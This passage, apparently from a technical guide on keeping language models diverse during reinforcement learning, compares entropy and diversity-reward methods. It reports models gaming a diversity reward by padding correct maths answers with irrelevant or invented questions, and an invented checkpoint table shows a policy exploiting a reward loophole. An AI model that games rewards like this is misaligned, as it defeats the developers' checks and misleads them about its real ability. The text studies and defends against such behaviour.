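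An entropy bonus acts more directly, but its size is hard to set. Verma tried a fixed bonus in two versions of the search agent. When the bonus was too small, entropy still collapsed, and a bonus large enough to prevent this made the agent's text incoherent. The pressure towards collapse changes during training, so a setting that works at step 50 may be wrong at step 200. One way to deal with this is to apply the bonus only after an alarm, as Tang and colleagues do.

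Raising the upper clipping limit delayed the collapse in Verma's next version but didn't prevent it. The best version used Clip-Cov, which leaves out of the update some of the tokens that have both unusually high probability and unusually high advantage. Reinforcing these tokens narrows the policy fastest, and Verma excluded only about 2 in 10,000 tokens. Entropy then stayed in a moderate range through step 750. Response length later collapsed in a different run with Clip-Cov, so the method doesn't always keep training stable.

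All these methods act on tokens, so they can raise entropy by adding synonyms. A developer who uses one should check whether the number of distinct answers rises too.

### Maximising entropy above a quality floor

Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, make entropy the goal and quality the constraint. Their method looks for the most varied policy whose average reward is at least as high as that of ordinary preference training. In the version that also limits drift from the reference policy, the solution is

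π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(λ₂/(λ₂ + 1)) · exp(λ₁r(y)/(λ₂ + 1))

where λ₁ and λ₂ depend on how tight the two constraints are. The exponent on the reference policy is below 1, so it flattens the reference policy's preferences among equally rewarded answers. Take the earlier example of two correct methods, which the usual optimum uses about 91% and 9% of the time. With λ₂ = 1 their 10-to-1 ratio becomes √10, or about 3.2 to 1, and the shares become 76% and 24%.

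A second version drops the reference policy, so every text with the same reward is equally probable at the optimum. This is risky when the reward has flaws, because an exploit that earns full reward would become as probable as any single correct answer, no matter how rare the exploit was before training. During reinforcement learning, the method encourages entropy only on correct answers, but an exploit that passes the check would count as correct.

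Pan and colleagues report that their method produced more varied answers than ordinary preference training, without a loss of quality, on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They did not test whether reward hacking increased, so a developer who tries the method should measure loophole exposure before and after.

### Rewarding answers for being different

A diversity reward is higher when a policy's answers differ more from one another. *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) samples several answers to each prompt and puts the similarities between their embeddings in a matrix L. It rewards the whole group in proportion to ln det(L + I), where det is the determinant and I is the identity matrix. For four answers, ln det(L + I) is 1.61 if all are identical, 2.20 if they form two unrelated pairs of duplicates, and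 2.77 if all are unrelated.

Two pairs of duplicates thus receive about half the possible increase. Under mean embedding distance they would receive two thirds of it, so finding a third and fourth distinct answer would add less. The researchers saw this effect when they trained a model to recommend a city and sampled 100 answers. The last column gives the Vendi score of those answers, treating different cities as unrelated.

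| Training reward | Different cities | Most common city | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 2 | Tokyo, 97 times | 1.1 |
| Quality and mean distance | 4 | New Orleans, 48 times | 3.0 |
| Quality and determinant | 11 | Budapest, 45 times | 4.6 |

On GSM8K, the model gamed the diversity reward by solving the problem and then adding irrelevant text. In one example, it worked out that Gretchen had 110 coins, then started on a multiple-choice question about powers of five. The extra text made the embeddings more different without affecting the correctness score, which depended only on the final answer.

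Chen and colleagues tried to close this loophole by multiplying the diversity reward by the similarity between prompt and response. The model then added text that resembled the prompt. When asked how long Bobby spends on lunch and breaks, for example, it made up and solved a second question about walking Bobby's dog.

The padding stopped when a reward model scored the whole response. With that scoring, adding the diversity reward barely changed the share of problems solved on one attempt (76.8% to 76.3%) and raised the share solved within ten attempts from 87.9% to 91.2%. But the developer has to replace a simple answer check with a learned reward, which has loopholes of its own. The weight of the diversity reward also matters. On an instruction-following task, weakening the term that limits it raised the share of distinct four-word sequences from 0.69 to 0.96 but cut the quality score from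 6.56 to 3.44.

Another precaution is to reward variety only among correct answers. In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared this with rewarding variety in all answers or only in wrong ones. Both alternatives made responses extremely long and sharply reduced test accuracy. A length penalty stopped the growth in length but didn't restore accuracy. Rewarding variety only among correct answers gave an average of 43.1% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 40.7% for GRPO with a raised upper clipping limit.

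This condition stops a policy from earning the bonus with varied nonsense that doesn't solve the problem. It doesn't by itself stop padding, because a correct answer followed by irrelevant text is still correct. Hu and colleagues also cap the bonus and reduce its weight over time, which limits the absolute size of the bonus a policy can get from padding.

GRPO can undo that limit. Suppose all eight answers to a prompt are correct, seven earn a bonus of 0.05, and a padded one earns 0.10. Without the bonus, the group would have no effect on training. With it, the padded answer has an advantage of (0.10 − 0.056)/0.018, or about 2.5, the same as a lone correct answer would have among seven wrong ones. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the bonus, however small it is. Without the division, the advantage is only 0.044. Tang and colleagues leave it out for a similar reason, to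 avoid magnifying small fluctuations in their judge's scores.

A developer who uses a diversity reward should score the whole response, avoid rescaling small differences, and read the answers that earn the largest bonuses.

### Prompting for several answers

In *Verbalized Sampling*, asking a model for several answers with their probabilities restored much of the lost variety. This changes only the prompt, not the policy, so it is the easiest remedy to try and to reverse. That makes it a good choice when users want options.

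It is less useful when the concern is training or evaluation. A policy that explores too little during reinforcement learning will continue to do so unless the developer also changes the training prompts. Estimating how often a model produces harmful output still requires ordinary samples, because the probabilities the model gives are not its actual propensities.

### When entropy grows too far

A remedy for entropy collapse can push entropy too high. Wu, Huang and colleagues (*Quantile Advantage Estimation*, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths with a raised upper clipping limit. Entropy did not collapse, but it surged between steps 10 and 80. After step 100 it stayed high and unstable, and accuracy stopped improving.

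High entropy did not mean the model was exploring well. Early on, the tokens it was least certain about included "wait" and "perhaps", which often introduce a second look at a problem. By step 80 they were mostly formulaic words such as "so" and "let". Changing the clipping limit affected accuracy somewhat but did not remove the plateau.

Most of the growth in entropy came from answers that scored below their group's average. Lowering the probability of a wrong answer spreads that probability over many alternatives without indicating which is better. Wu and colleagues therefore replaced the group average with a threshold. In one of their settings, only the correct answers to a prompt affect training if at most 60% are correct, and only the wrong ones do if more than 60% are correct. They report steadier entropy and higher accuracy.

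In this run, performance levelled off. If the entropy bonus is too large, as in Verma's experiments, the text itself can break down. An alarm should therefore respond to a sustained rise in entropy as well as a fall when the score has stopped improving. Weakening whatever is holding entropy up corrects a rise, but rolling back with a stronger bonus would make it worse.

### Why training on a reading spoils it

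When a diversity score isn't used in training, a rise often means that the policy is giving more varied answers. Once the score is part of the reward, a rise may only mean that the policy has found an easy way to increase it. In the GSM8K example, padding increased the embedding distance, so the distance no longer indicated whether the model knew several ways to solve the problem.

Token entropy has the same weakness when a developer rolls back a model and resumes training with an entropy bonus. The bonus rewards higher entropy, so a recovery in entropy shows only that the bonus worked. To judge whether useful exploration has returned, the developer needs a measure that the bonus doesn't target, such as accuracy on new problems or the number of different correct methods the model uses.

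A developer who trains on one diversity measure should therefore monitor another with different weaknesses. For example, they could cut each response after its final answer and have people count the different methods in a sample. Switching to a second embedding model is not enough, because irrelevant text changes its embeddings too.

Selecting checkpoints by diversity score causes a milder form of the same problem. If 20 equally diverse checkpoints have scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score will average about 0.19 above the true value. Scoring the chosen checkpoint again with fresh samples removes this bias.

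### A worked checkpoint report

A checkpoint report lists diversity alongside the readings it helps to interpret. In the invented example below, the developer compares the reward with a stricter check at each checkpoint, measures the most exposed loophole at 256 responses per training step, and repeats a red-team exercise covering ten known types of failure. They also sample ten answers to each of 300 harmful requests.

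| Reading | Start | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Vendi score, 16 answers | 3.4 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Answers the reward accepts | 40% | 55% | 63% | 68% |
| Answers that are correct | 39% | 54% | 62% | 62% |
| Highest loophole exposure | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 13.8 |
| Red-team failure types found | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
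| Attack diversity, relative to start | 1 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Harmful answers out of 3,000 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

At step 100, entropy has fallen by a quarter, but the answers are nearly as varied as before and many more are correct, so training should continue.

At step 200, diversity has fallen sharply. Correctness is still rising, so the alarm rule has not triggered and there is no reason to roll back yet. But the safety results look better than they are. The red team found fewer types of failure, but its attacks had also become less varied. The harmful answers have disappeared from the test, but if all ten answers to each request now agree, 3,000 answers amount to only 300 independent samples, and the rate of harmful answers to new requests could still be as high as 1%. The developer should try a different attacker and more requests before concluding that the model has become safer.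 Exposure has also risen sixfold, which is a good reason to fix that loophole now.

Step 300 is the checkpoint that most needs action, although entropy and the Vendi score have hardly changed by then and an alarm based on diversity would not trigger. The share of answers that earn the reward is five percentage points higher than at step 200, but no more answers are correct. The increase comes from answers that exploit the loophole. The developer should return to step 200, close the loophole and resume training. An entropy bonus would not help, because the policy would still earn rewards for the exploit.

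The same reasoning applies to other combinations:

| Diversity | Other readings | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Correctness rises and exposure stays low | Continue |
| Falls | Correctness stops rising over several checks | Roll back, then restore exploration |
| Falls | The reward rises but correctness does not | Stop, read the answers and fix the reward |
| Falls | Tests find fewer failures | Broaden the tests before accepting the result |
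| Falls, on requests to refuse | Harmful answers become rarer | Keep the change, and test for unnecessary refusals |
| Steady | Exposure rises | Fix the loophole |
| Rises | Correctness or quality falls | Weaken the entropy term and look for padding or gibberish |

Outside readers depend on what a developer publishes, mainly in the system card, which describes a model's tests at release. To judge whether a developer tracked diversity well, they would need diversity scores from before and after each training stage, the prompts, the number of answers per prompt and the sampling settings. They would also need to know whether the developer trained on the score, so an entropy curve alone would not be enough.
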